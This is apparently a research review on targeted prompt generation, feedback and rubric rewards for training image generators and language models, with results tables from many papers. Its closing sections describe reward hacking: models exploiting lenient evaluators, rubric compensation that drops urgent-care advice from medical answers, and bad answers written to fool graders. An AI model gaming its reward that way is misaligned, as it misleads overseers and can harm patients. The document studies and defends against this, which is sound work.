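1. Language models build a test set, once. They list specific subjects in ten areas, such as animals, food and graphic design. Each subject gets one to four requirements, such as a count, a colour or a position. GPT-4.1 turns these into prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each. The result is 2,609 prompts with rubrics.
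2. The current generator makes images for 120 of these prompts, chosen at random, and GPT-4.1-mini marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the results, looks for recurring failures and writes 480 new prompts. Its instructions ask for a clear majority on weak skills, a smaller portion on middling skills and a few on skills the generator already has.
4. The generator trains on the new prompts for 20 steps. The reward is the share of criteria that an image meets.
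5. The process returns to step 2 with the updated generator.

One test prompt asks for two cream-coloured puppies side by side on a steel exam table. Its three criteria are the number of puppies, their colour and their position, so a picture of three cream puppies side by side would score 2/3. If many images in the report fail on counts, GPT-5.4 should write more prompts with counts. A 400-step run repeats the loop 20 times and uses 9,600 training prompts.

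GPT-5.4 returns only the prompts, so a developer has to infer the suspected weaknesses from them instead of checking a list. Asking for that list first, with the test results that support each item, would fix this with little extra work.

### Results on four generators

The table compares APT with a training set that human experts assembled. Both used the same number of prompts and the same method of writing criteria and computing rewards. Each result is an average over five benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

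| Generator | Before training | Hand-made set | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.06 | 68.61 | 71.26 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 48.34 | 55.94 | 57.92 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47.11 | 52.32 | 57.81 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.92 | 64.05 | 67.72 |

APT did best on all four. But on Lens, training on the hand-made set produced about four-fifths of APT's improvement, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a broad set of prompts. APT's largest lead was on FLUX.1-dev, and about three-quarters of that lead came from one benchmark, CVTG-2K, which measures how accurately a model renders words in images.

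The comparison also changes who wrote the prompts. The researchers did not run a stricter control, in which GPT-5.4 would write 9,600 varied prompts without seeing any test results.

Both kinds of training made the images less varied. Lens's diversity score fell from 0.257 to 0.184 with the hand-made set and to 0.174 with APT.

### What each part of APT contributes

The researchers then changed one part of APT at a time and trained Lens again.

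| Version | Average | Difference from full APT |
|---|---|---|
| Full APT | 71.26 | |
| Diagnosis from the OneIG-EN benchmark's prompts | 70.85 | −0.41 |
| Only the weakest skills | 70.64 | −0.62 |
| No renewed diagnosis after the first | 70.34 | −0.92 |
| Fewer diagnostic criteria | 69.08 | −2.18 |
| Diagnosis from GenEval's prompts | 66.45 | −4.81 |

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so we don't know how much the average would vary if they trained the same version twice. For a rough sense of scale, the average ranged from 68.83 to 72.27 when they replaced GPT-5.4 with each of seven other language models. The lowest is almost the same as the result with the hand-made set. Differences of less than one point are therefore weak evidence that a part of APT matters.

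In the version with fewer diagnostic criteria, GPT-5.4 still received the full test results, and the researchers removed only the instructions to look for problems with spatial relations, written text and attributes such as count. GenEval and CVTG-2K test these skills. Lens's GenEval score for position was 0.668 in this version, compared with 0.835 for full APT. This difference is easy to misread, because GPT-5.4 may simply have written fewer prompts about positions, whether or not Lens was weak at them. In the reward-code experiment described earlier, a fixed list of common failures also produced much of the gain.

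The clearest result is that a narrow diagnosis does harm. GenEval's 553 prompts follow six templates. When APT used them for diagnosis, Lens's GenEval score rose to 0.887, above the 0.859 it reached with full APT, but its score fell on DPG, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts. The effect was worse on SD3.5-Medium, whose position score rose from 0.260 to 0.680 while its score for giving each object the right attributes fell from 0.560 to 0.363. Its average over the five benchmarks was 50.07, less than two points higher than before training.

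### Keeping mastered tasks in the mix

APT includes some prompts for skills the generator already has, to keep it from losing them. The ablation offers little support for this choice. Training only on the weakest skills lowered the average by 0.62 points, nearly all because of one benchmark, and slightly raised the OneIG-EN score. The losses on SD3.5-Medium are a better reason to keep a broad mix of prompts.

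Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, use a simple rule to divide new mathematics problems between categories:

new problems for a category = total × its failure rate / sum of all failure rates

With 480 new prompts and failure rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, the three categories would get 288, 144 and 48 prompts, so the category the model has nearly mastered still gets a tenth of them. The new prompts are added to the original training set, which is kept in full.

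They keep a new problem only if the model solves it roughly 25% to 75% of the time. Within that range, at least 90% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, which gives GRPO a training signal. APT needs this filter less because its reward gives partial credit, so two imperfect images can still earn different rewards.

A model's weak skills can be basic ones, so training on the hardest tasks may not target them. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model identify the skills missing from a small model's wrong answers in mathematics, and some were as simple as basic algebra. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems that use the missing skills raised its average score from 30.5 to 36.5, while fine-tuning it on only the hardest problems raised it to 33.3.

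A broad mix of training data doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old skills, so the developer still has to test them. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing targeted data with the original data at a fixed ratio. The team then tests the model on a fixed set of hard cases and checks separately for losses on other tasks.

### Data made for another model

To test whether each generator needs its own data, the APT researchers trained all four for 200 steps on the prompts APT had generated for each of the others. Every generator had its highest average score across three benchmarks when trained on its own data. If the source made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

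The advantage of using a model's own prompts varies a lot. Lens averaged 61.40 with its own prompts, 60.88 with those for FLUX.1-dev and 58.93 with those for LongCat-Image. On GenEval, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.751 with its own prompts and 0.679 with those for Lens, but LongCat-Image did about as well with FLUX.1-dev's prompts (0.827) as with its own (0.828).

A generator training on its own data had a second advantage, because APT wrote the prompts in response to that generator's progress during the run. The other generators trained on prompts collected from another generator's run. Training a fresh copy of Lens on the prompts from the first Lens run would show how much of the benefit comes from adapting prompts to the generator's progress as it trains.

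### One evaluator for the diagnosis and the reward

In APT, GPT-4.1-mini writes the criteria, finds the failures and supplies the reward, so its mistakes affect both the choice of new prompts and the reward. Suppose it often accepts images of three cats when the prompt asks for two. The report then shows no problem with counting, GPT-5.4 writes few prompts to train it, and images with the wrong number of cats earn full marks.

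The opposite mistake, finding a failure in a correct image, may be worse. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini counts a cat's reflection as another cat. The report then lists mirrors as a weakness, so GPT-5.4 writes many more prompts with mirrors, and correct images lose reward on all of them. Training on a fixed set of prompts would produce the same wrong rewards, but APT concentrates training on the prompts where they occur. The next report comes from the same evaluator, so a generator that had learned to leave out reflections would appear to have improved.

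The benchmarks provide a partial check because none of them supplied prompts for the main runs, and GenEval uses an object detector, so the gains there don't depend on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments. But benchmark results can't show which of the reported failures were real. A developer could use a different evaluator for the diagnosis and have people check a sample of the failures before anyone writes new prompts.

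### Does the targeting cause the gain?

In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) chose the weaknesses once, by hand. They started from visual patterns known to confuse models when they interpret images, and found five categories that often produced failed pictures: relative position, orientation, written text, counting, and structural features such as a missing handle. A language model expanded about 50 examples per category into roughly 3,500 prompts.

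The researchers trained BAGEL, a model that can write out its reasoning before it makes an image, on 100 of its own images per prompt. Images with higher rewards had more influence on the update. They then repeated the training with two other prompt sets, keeping the total number of images the same.

| Training prompts | GenEval | DPG | Text rendering (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.020 |
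| General image captions | 0.79 | 84.23 | 0.008 |
| Prompts in GenEval's style | 0.82 | 83.16 | 0.006 |
| Weakness-targeted prompts | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.189 |

Only the text-rendering result clearly favours the targeted set over both alternatives. Chen and colleagues tested the untrained model, without reasoning, on GenEval with 11 random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.006, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Scoring the same images twice on DPG can change the score by 0.3.

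They don't attribute even the improvement in text to targeting alone. About 32% of the targeted prompts call for written text, compared with 4% of the captions and none of the GenEval-style prompts, and any set with that many text prompts might have helped. The targeted prompts also produced a wider range of rewards, which gives the model more to learn from.

Their results also show that a report can identify the right weakness without identifying its cause. The untrained BAGEL scores 0.020 on text when it reasons first and 0.244 when it doesn't. Turning off the reasoning raises the text score more than training on the targeted prompts does, but it makes BAGEL worse at pictures that need world knowledge.

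The best-controlled evidence for targeting comes from language models. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped rubric criteria by the skill each one tests and found the groups that a model failed most often. A stronger model then wrote about 1,000 training examples for those skills and, for comparison, the same number from randomly chosen prompts in the same field. The targeted examples gave a higher average in all eight comparisons, which covered four models in both finance and law. Four gains were between 3.1 and 8.4 points, and the other four were 1.4 points or less. The researchers repeated the tests but do not report repeating the fine-tuning.

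### Creating failures on purpose

APT can't use a mistake until the generator makes it. F-GPS, a 2026 method from *What to Show and How to Show*, instead creates examples of known mistakes. It breaks recurring failures down into small visual programs that can be combined to produce faulty images without changing the rest of the content. For example, a program might change one letter on a shop sign from "OPEN" to "OPFN". Training on pairs of correct and faulty images teaches the generator to prefer the correct version. The paper tests the method on text in images and reports that images follow their prompts better.

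The advantage is that the two images differ only in the fault. When a generator makes both images, they usually also differ in background, lighting and layout, so training can't isolate the difference that mattered. *Di3PO* addresses the same problem with pairs that differ in one chosen region, and reports better text in images than ordinary preference training produces. Some pairs contain no useful difference. *OSPO* (2026) calls a pair ambiguous if both images meet exactly the same requirements.

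But an artificial mistake has to resemble the generator's real ones. If the generator merges the strokes of letters, training on swapped letters may not help. A convincingly malformed paw is also harder to program than a wrong letter. APT suits failures that a developer can describe in a prompt but can't easily program.

### When to change the data and when to change the reward

New prompts help only if the reward scores successful outputs above failed ones. To check this, a developer can collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one with the fault and one without, and count how often the reward scores the faultless one higher. When Chen and colleagues did this for all their categories together, their reward was correct about 75% of the time, while individual people agreed with the rest of the panel 94% of the time. Checking each category separately would show where the reward is weakest.

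| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| The generator sometimes succeeds and the reward prefers the good outputs, but few training prompts test the skill | The data |
| The reward often prefers the faulty output or scores both the same | The reward |
| The generator almost never succeeds | Easier prompts, or examples of correct outputs to imitate |
| The reward is right and the training set already has many such prompts | Probably neither, since the cause may lie elsewhere |

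Some failures occur because the task is impossible or broken, not because the generator lacks a skill. *Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trains agents that operate desktop software, and counts a failure only if a stronger agent completes the same task. This removes most of the impossible or broken tasks.

Some failures occur only when a prompt combines several demands. If a generator counts cats correctly except when the picture also contains a sign, more prompts about cats alone won't fix the problem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) finds such combinations in mathematics and samples more training data for them.

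None of these experiments establishes how many failures in a category justify new training data, but statistics give a rough guide. Gupta and colleagues ignore groups with 30 or fewer criteria. If 15 of 30 test outputs fail, the true failure rate is probably between 33% and 67%, which is enough to justify some new prompts. If 3 of 30 fail, it could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. *Mind the Gap* (2026) sorts 21 failures in image editing into groups of nine, seven and five, and suggests a different remedy for each. Those groups are large enough to suggest remedies but too small to show which problem is most common.

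The categories with the worst results tend to include some that did badly by chance, so it's worth retesting them on fresh prompts before collecting new data. Measuring the improvement takes more tests than finding the weakness. With 100 outputs before training and 100 after, a developer would usually detect a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 30%, but with 30 of each they would usually miss it.

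Changing the reward takes fewer examples if the pairs are clear. With 30 pairs, a developer has about a four-in-five chance of telling a reward that is right 75% of the time from one that does no better than chance. For a rare but serious failure, such as a fabricated drug dose, waiting for 30 examples could take thousands of outputs. Writing test prompts that are likely to provoke the failure is quicker.

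## Why accurate feedback often produces no correction

Even when an evaluator describes a failure correctly, the next output can still contain it. If an upscaling program that runs after the generator merges a cat's toes, training the generator on more images of paws won't help. The table lists four reasons a correct diagnosis may not lead to a fix.

| Reason | What the developer sees | Test |
|---|---|---|
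| The model does not use the feedback | The next attempt repeats the error | Compare the feedback with a plain "try again" from the same point |
| The model lacks the ability | Attempts keep failing, however specific the feedback | Sample many fresh attempts, without the failed one in view |
| The correction does not last | The revised output is right, but the error returns on the next prompt | Test on new prompts without the feedback |
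| The label names a symptom and not its cause | The repair changes the marked spot, and the failure returns or moves | Try the proposed repair and several alternatives from the same state |

### When the model does not use the feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested models with nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, a full solution if the dataset had one, and all the earlier attempts. It then explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The model had up to ten attempts. The experiments covered three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

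Most of the models' improvement came in the first two to four attempts. After ten, even the best models were still below the accuracy they would have reached if they had acted on all the good feedback, by 15% to 25% on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% on GPQA. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there is only a handful of problems.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that the two Claude versions never corrected. Depending on the dataset, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. On two of the four datasets, it attributed 25% to 31% to feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant, even though GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the feedback, had access to the correct answer.

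Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- Overconfidence: the probability a model gave to its first answer did not predict whether it would correct that answer.
- Familiarity: models were not consistently more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Long reasoning: problems with more steps were not clearly harder to correct.
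- Stubborn questions: different models got stuck on different questions.

Models often repeated wrong answers, so the researchers also sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those the model had already tried. This helped but did not close the gap, and the cause of the gap remains unknown. On multiple-choice questions, discarding repeated answers would help even a model that ignored the feedback, because ruling out wrong options makes a guess more likely to succeed.

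Large models do much better when told what their answers are missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 problems with about ten yes-or-no criteria each, and told them which criteria their answers had missed. By the fifth attempt, most of the commercial models and the open models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find its own mistakes, it gained 1.8 points. A missed criterion is almost an instruction to add something, so it is probably easier to act on than a comment that one step of a proof is wrong.

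*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models failed to solve many hard reasoning problems even after several rounds of feedback. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash received two precise corrections to its answer about a differential equation and repeated the identical answer after each, the second time without any reasoning.

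Training can make a model better at using feedback. Klissarov and colleagues trained Flash on mathematics dialogues, rewarding it for reaching the right answer within a limited number of turns. Its average score on three other kinds of task, with feedback available, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, though about two-thirds of the gain came from one set of linguistics puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left the average at 31.9%. The researchers also ask whether training a model to use feedback could encourage sycophancy, since a model that accepts corrections more readily may accept wrong ones too.

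The "try again" test shows whether a model uses the details in its feedback. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) applies the test to four models that translate written requirements into a formal logic about time. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points lower when the researchers replaced specific corrections with a message that the answer was wrong, so these models did use the details.

Feedback can get credit for corrections the model would have made anyway, unless the model is also tested without it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in the naturalistic test data with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without.

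### Repeating a call that just failed

Feedback can even make an error more likely. When a language model's call to a software tool fails, the program that runs the model usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to write the same wrong call before and after this step.

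In a comparison of four possible calls, the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, the models repeated the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. The rates were 43%, 41% and 27% for three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 0% for the other two, but the failed call became more likely in all six.

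The models might have misread the error message, or they might have copied a call that was now in their context. To separate these effects, Gumaan paired the same failed call with a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded." If p is the probability of writing the call again, then

log p(after error) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral reply) − log p(before)] + [log p(after error) − log p(after neutral reply)].

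The first bracket measures copying, because the neutral reply doesn't reveal whether the call worked. The second measures the effect of the error message. On tool calls, the brackets averaged about 14.5 and 2.8, so copying accounted for 83% of the increase. In a separate test on program repair, the error message slightly lowered the probability of repetition, but copying raised it far more.

Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in how the program presents failures, not in how well the model understands error messages. The evidence for copying is strong, but it doesn't rule out misreading. A model that used an error message well should be much less likely to repeat the call after that message than after a neutral reply, but on tool calls all six models were slightly more likely to repeat it.

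Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks with different ways of handling a failed call.

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Block the exact call during generation | 8% | 42% |
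| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt was worst because greedy decoding produces the same call again from the same context. Blocking the call greatly reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks the model completed. In one run, the model kept the wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls improved task completion without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan does not explain why. Copying was weaker in the larger models within each family, and nobody has shown that larger agents have the same problem.

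### When the model lacks the ability

Besides repeating itself, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote ordinary sentences instead of the required tool calls in 18% of its actions. Better error messages may not help much when a model lacks a basic skill.

One of the multiplication tasks in *Feedback Friction* may show the same limit. Both Claude versions became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% in base 16, even after ten attempts. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the planning puzzles with any kind of feedback. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of them with one style of prompt and the most helpful feedback, but with another style it did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

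Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a wrong attempt can mislead a capable model. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows this with a teacher model that completes a smaller student's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher first attempted each problem 16 times from scratch. On problems it solved at least half the time, its average success rate was 82%. The rate fell to 29% when it continued from near the end of the student's wrong solution, and 35% of these continuations ended with the student's wrong answer, compared with 1% of attempts from scratch.

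The teacher could still recognise the errors. When asked to list the mistakes in the student's work, it was right on 73% to 81% of them, and this share hardly depended on whether it could continue the work correctly. When it tried the remaining problems from scratch, it succeeded only 14% of the time, so most were probably too hard for it.

A developer can run the same test by sampling fresh attempts. If the generator often succeeds, it has the ability, and removing the failed attempt from its context may help. If it nearly always fails, the developer can supply one missing piece at a time, such as a table of single-digit products for multiplication in base 16. A generator that succeeds with the table can carry out the procedure but hasn't learned the products, so training it on long multiplication would target a skill it already has.

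### When the correction does not last

A model may correct an output while the feedback is in its context, then make the same mistake on the next prompt. Klissarov and colleagues trained Flash to use corrections within a conversation, but they don't resolve how to make those corrections permanent. Self-distillation is meant to make them permanent, but it risks the information leakage described earlier.

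CriticOPD, the method that *Recovering Reliable Supervision* proposes, also trains the student to manage without the feedback:

1. The student solves a problem. If it gets the answer wrong, the teacher reads the solution alongside the correct answer, quotes each mistake and suggests a fix.
2. The student keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last mistake. It then reads the feedback and writes a new ending.
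3. The student trains on the teacher's scores for the new ending. As in self-distillation, only the teacher has the feedback in its context.

The benefit of CriticOPD carried over to new problems. Tested without critiques on six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.1% accuracy before training, 50.1% after ordinary distillation from the same teacher, and 54.7% after CriticOPD.

They also varied the feedback that the student and teacher received, using one training run per version.

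| Feedback | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |

The specific critique beat the generic message by only 0.6 points, about as much as results can vary between runs. With the generic message, the student still achieved about two-thirds of CriticOPD's improvement over ordinary distillation.

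However, the generic version still used part of the diagnosis, because in every version the teacher found the last mistake and the student restarted from there. The comparison therefore tests whether the critique's wording adds anything when the student already restarts from the mistake. Restarting from a random paragraph with the same generic message would show how much locating the mistake contributes. Giving only the answer worked less well than ordinary distillation, probably because the student learned to state the answer without correcting its reasoning.

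The researchers also gave both trained students partial solutions to problems from a benchmark outside the training data. The CriticOPD student reached the right answer 2.3 points more often than the student from ordinary distillation when the partial solution was wrong, and the two did equally well when it was correct. CriticOPD seems to have taught the student to recover from mistakes, although the effect was small.

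Some systems keep lessons in a written memory instead of changing the model's weights. *Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan and revise images and other visual media, proposes testing such a memory on later tasks. The developer runs each task with the stored lessons, without them, and with lessons from unrelated tasks. If all three runs do equally well, the correction hasn't carried over.

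### When the label names a symptom

An error message may identify a failed test without showing which decision caused the failure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, using SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier. They allowed only one attempt at each prompt, so the teacher had the raw feedback but no successful attempt to use as an example.

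On FiNER, which involves tagging financial terms in company filings, SDPO then did much worse than with eight attempts. Training raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 40.9%.

RESD has the model explain why each failed attempt went wrong and what would have prevented it. The model also writes general lessons in a list called the playbook, which the teacher reads in later training steps. With these two additions, SDPO with one attempt recovered most or all of the loss on FiNER.

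In one example, the model had to write a program that accepts any sequence of coloured symbols containing BRBR. The first version referred to a state that did not exist, so it failed every test. A later version passed 84% of the tests but rejected GBRBR. This was a symptom of a rule that rejected any sequence starting with a symbol outside the pattern. A patch that skipped only a leading G would have passed this test and still rejected YBRBR.

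The model's explanation identified the rule, and the playbook recorded that the program should skip such symbols. The next version passed 96% of the tests, but it applied this too broadly and looped forever when the sequence ended in the middle of a match. After a further explanation limited the skipping to sequences with symbols left, the program passed every test.

The complete method also stores successful solutions. The researchers removed one part at a time and measured the average share of tests passed on this kind of programming task.

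| Version | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Full RESD | 77.0% |
| Without explanations | 51.4% |
| Without the playbook | 60.7% |
| Without stored solutions | 60.2% |
| SDPO with one attempt | 37.7% |

Explanations mattered most here but did not account for the whole gain. On FiNER, removing them lowered the share of correct tags by only 1.2 points. A version of SDPO that also learned from its own successes reached 50.3% accuracy on FiNER, close to the full method's 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether each explanation identified the true cause.

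In the tests behind CriticOPD, another model checked critiques of written reasoning by labelling each listed mistake as a new mistake, a result of an earlier mistake, a restatement of an earlier wrong result, or not a mistake. Between 73% and 81% of the listed mistakes were real, but that figure includes all of the first three types, so the share that identified where the reasoning first went wrong may be lower. A developer who wants to fix causes should count only the new mistakes.

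### Finding the faulty part of a system

Many image systems have several parts. One model may rewrite the user's prompt, another may retrieve reference images, and a mask may mark the area to edit. A generator then draws the image and an evaluator checks it. The evaluator can describe a bad result accurately without identifying which part caused it.

Huang and colleagues recommend a version of the intervention test described at the start. The developer makes the repair that the diagnosis implies and compares it with an unrelated edit, starting both from the same state and giving both the same budget.

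The survey also recommends measuring how often a repair works when the diagnosis is correct. Suppose the diagnosis is correct in 80% of cases and the repair then works half the time. Then 40% of all cases are correctly diagnosed and repaired, and perfect diagnosis would raise this only to 50%. The developer would gain more by improving the repair. The survey reports no experiment that applies these evaluation proposals.

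### One failure, five possible repairs

Suppose a user wants a sign reading "FRESH BREAD" added to a photograph of a bakery, and the finished sign reads "FRESH BRFAD". The evaluator correctly reports garbled lettering. The developer restores the saved state from before the edit and changes one part at a time.

| Possible source | What to try | Repair if the test points to this source |
|---|---|---|
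| Rewritten prompt | Use the user's exact words | Make the rewriting model copy quoted text unchanged |
| Retrieved reference | Remove the reference image | Exclude references with illegible signs |
| Mask | Extend the mask to cover the whole sign | Choose mask sizes that leave room for the text |
| Generator | Ask for the words alone, in large letters on a plain background | If this fails too, train on lettering or add the text with a font |
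| Evaluator | Ask two people to read the sign | If they read it correctly, fix the evaluator and leave the generator alone |

The evaluator is worth checking first because the check takes little effort. Repairing a fault that doesn't exist can damage something that works, as with the false alarms in the reward-code experiment.

Suppose people confirm the misspelling, and the developer makes 20 images for each of the other changes, using the same 20 random seeds. In this invented example, the sign is spelled correctly in 3 images with no change, 4 with the user's exact words, 3 without the reference and 14 with the larger mask. With an unrelated edit, such as a new colour for the awning, it is correct in 3.

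These results favour the mask, but a larger mask also lets the generator redraw more of the picture. The developer can test whether that explains the improvement by extending the mask by the same area away from the sign. If only 3 signs are correct again, the letters probably needed more room.

If no single change had worked, the generator would not necessarily be at fault. The rewritten prompt might contain the misspelling and the mask might also be too small, so fixing only one would leave the sign wrong. The developer should try pairs of changes before paying to retrain the generator.

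Enlarging the mask by hand fixes only this picture. If the system chooses another small mask when the next user asks for "OPEN LATE", the lettering will probably be garbled again, so the developer has to change the rule that sets the mask size. If the generator also misspells large words on a plain background, a better mask won't be enough, and adding the text with a font is probably the easiest fix.

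## Checking that the failure was fixed and not hidden

After a developer changes a mask rule or retrains a generator, the evaluator may report fewer failures even though the outputs are no better. Training favours any change that raises the reward, whether or not it fixes the failure.

Suppose a rubric for answers about a baby's fever has one critical criterion, saying clearly when to seek urgent care, with a weight of 5. It also has three easy criteria, such as a reminder to give fluids, with a weight of 2 each. An answer that meets only the easy criteria scores 6/11, or 0.55, while one that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/11, or 0.45. If both are in the same GRPO group, the update favours the answer without the urgent-care advice. Researchers call this compensation, because points for easy criteria make up for missing the critical one. Raising the critical weight to 7 would reverse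 the order, but adding a fourth easy criterion would reverse it again.

### Compensation in medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of rubric criteria and scored its medical answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria.

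| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Answers that were 42% shorter did about as badly, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data don't explain it either.

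The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, the critical criterion and one easy criterion could form a group of weight 7, and the other two a group of weight 4. The answer that meets only the easy criteria would score 4/11, and one that meets only the first group would score 7/11.

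ProRubric recovered about 38% of the lost appropriateness. Asking for one overall score did equally well, so the main benefit seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, and answers after training with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing.

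Before training, a developer can edit existing answers and score them again to check whether gains in one part of the score offset losses in another. When researchers did this for 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. If the two effects add up, replacing the key recommendation with an unanalysed item would raise the reward by 6.4 points. Under ProRubric, the same swap would leave the reward unchanged, which is better but still doesn't discourage it.

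*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images. An answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the fever example, the answer without urgent advice would get 0 and the one with only urgent advice would keep its 5/11. The paper's full method beat ordinary training on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, but it also changed how the evaluator checked each criterion, so these results don't isolate the rule's effect.

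Strict rules can also weaken the training signal, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get 0. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria into one group left about two-thirds of GRPO's answer groups with identical rewards.

### Wrong credit and missing criteria

A generator can also exploit the evaluator's mistakes or failures the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. Three stronger models regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

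Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training evaluator had just started to mark as met. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three stronger models reject / weight of all new credits.

With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, but this agreement was a poor predictor of the rise because training favours answers that the evaluator scores too highly.

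Most of the false credits were of three types, which were about equally common. The evaluator gave full credit for part of a requirement, for something the answer never stated, or for a related topic instead of the exact claim. The most common specific mistake was marking a criterion as met when the answer contained only one of two required things. ProRubric also risks this because its evaluator gives a single verdict on a whole group of criteria. A developer could instead have the evaluator judge each criterion separately and have a program check that all of them passed.

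An evaluator can be accurate on ordinary answers and still credit bad answers designed to fool it. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 such bad answers to test their evaluator, which extracts a value from each answer where possible and uses a program to compare it with the correct value. Removing the program slightly raised accuracy on ordinary answers, from 95.0% to 95.3%, but it also raised the share of bad answers wrongly credited from 18.0% to 21.2%.

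Training against an imperfect evaluator doesn't always lead the generator to exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task with an exact checker to measure the true reward, which started at 0.731. Training against one overgenerous evaluator lowered the true reward to 0.667, while that evaluator's score was 0.940. Training against a language model as the evaluator raised the true reward to 0.865, close to the 0.871 from training on the exact checker. An overgenerous evaluator does harm when the generator can learn to produce the outputs it overrates.

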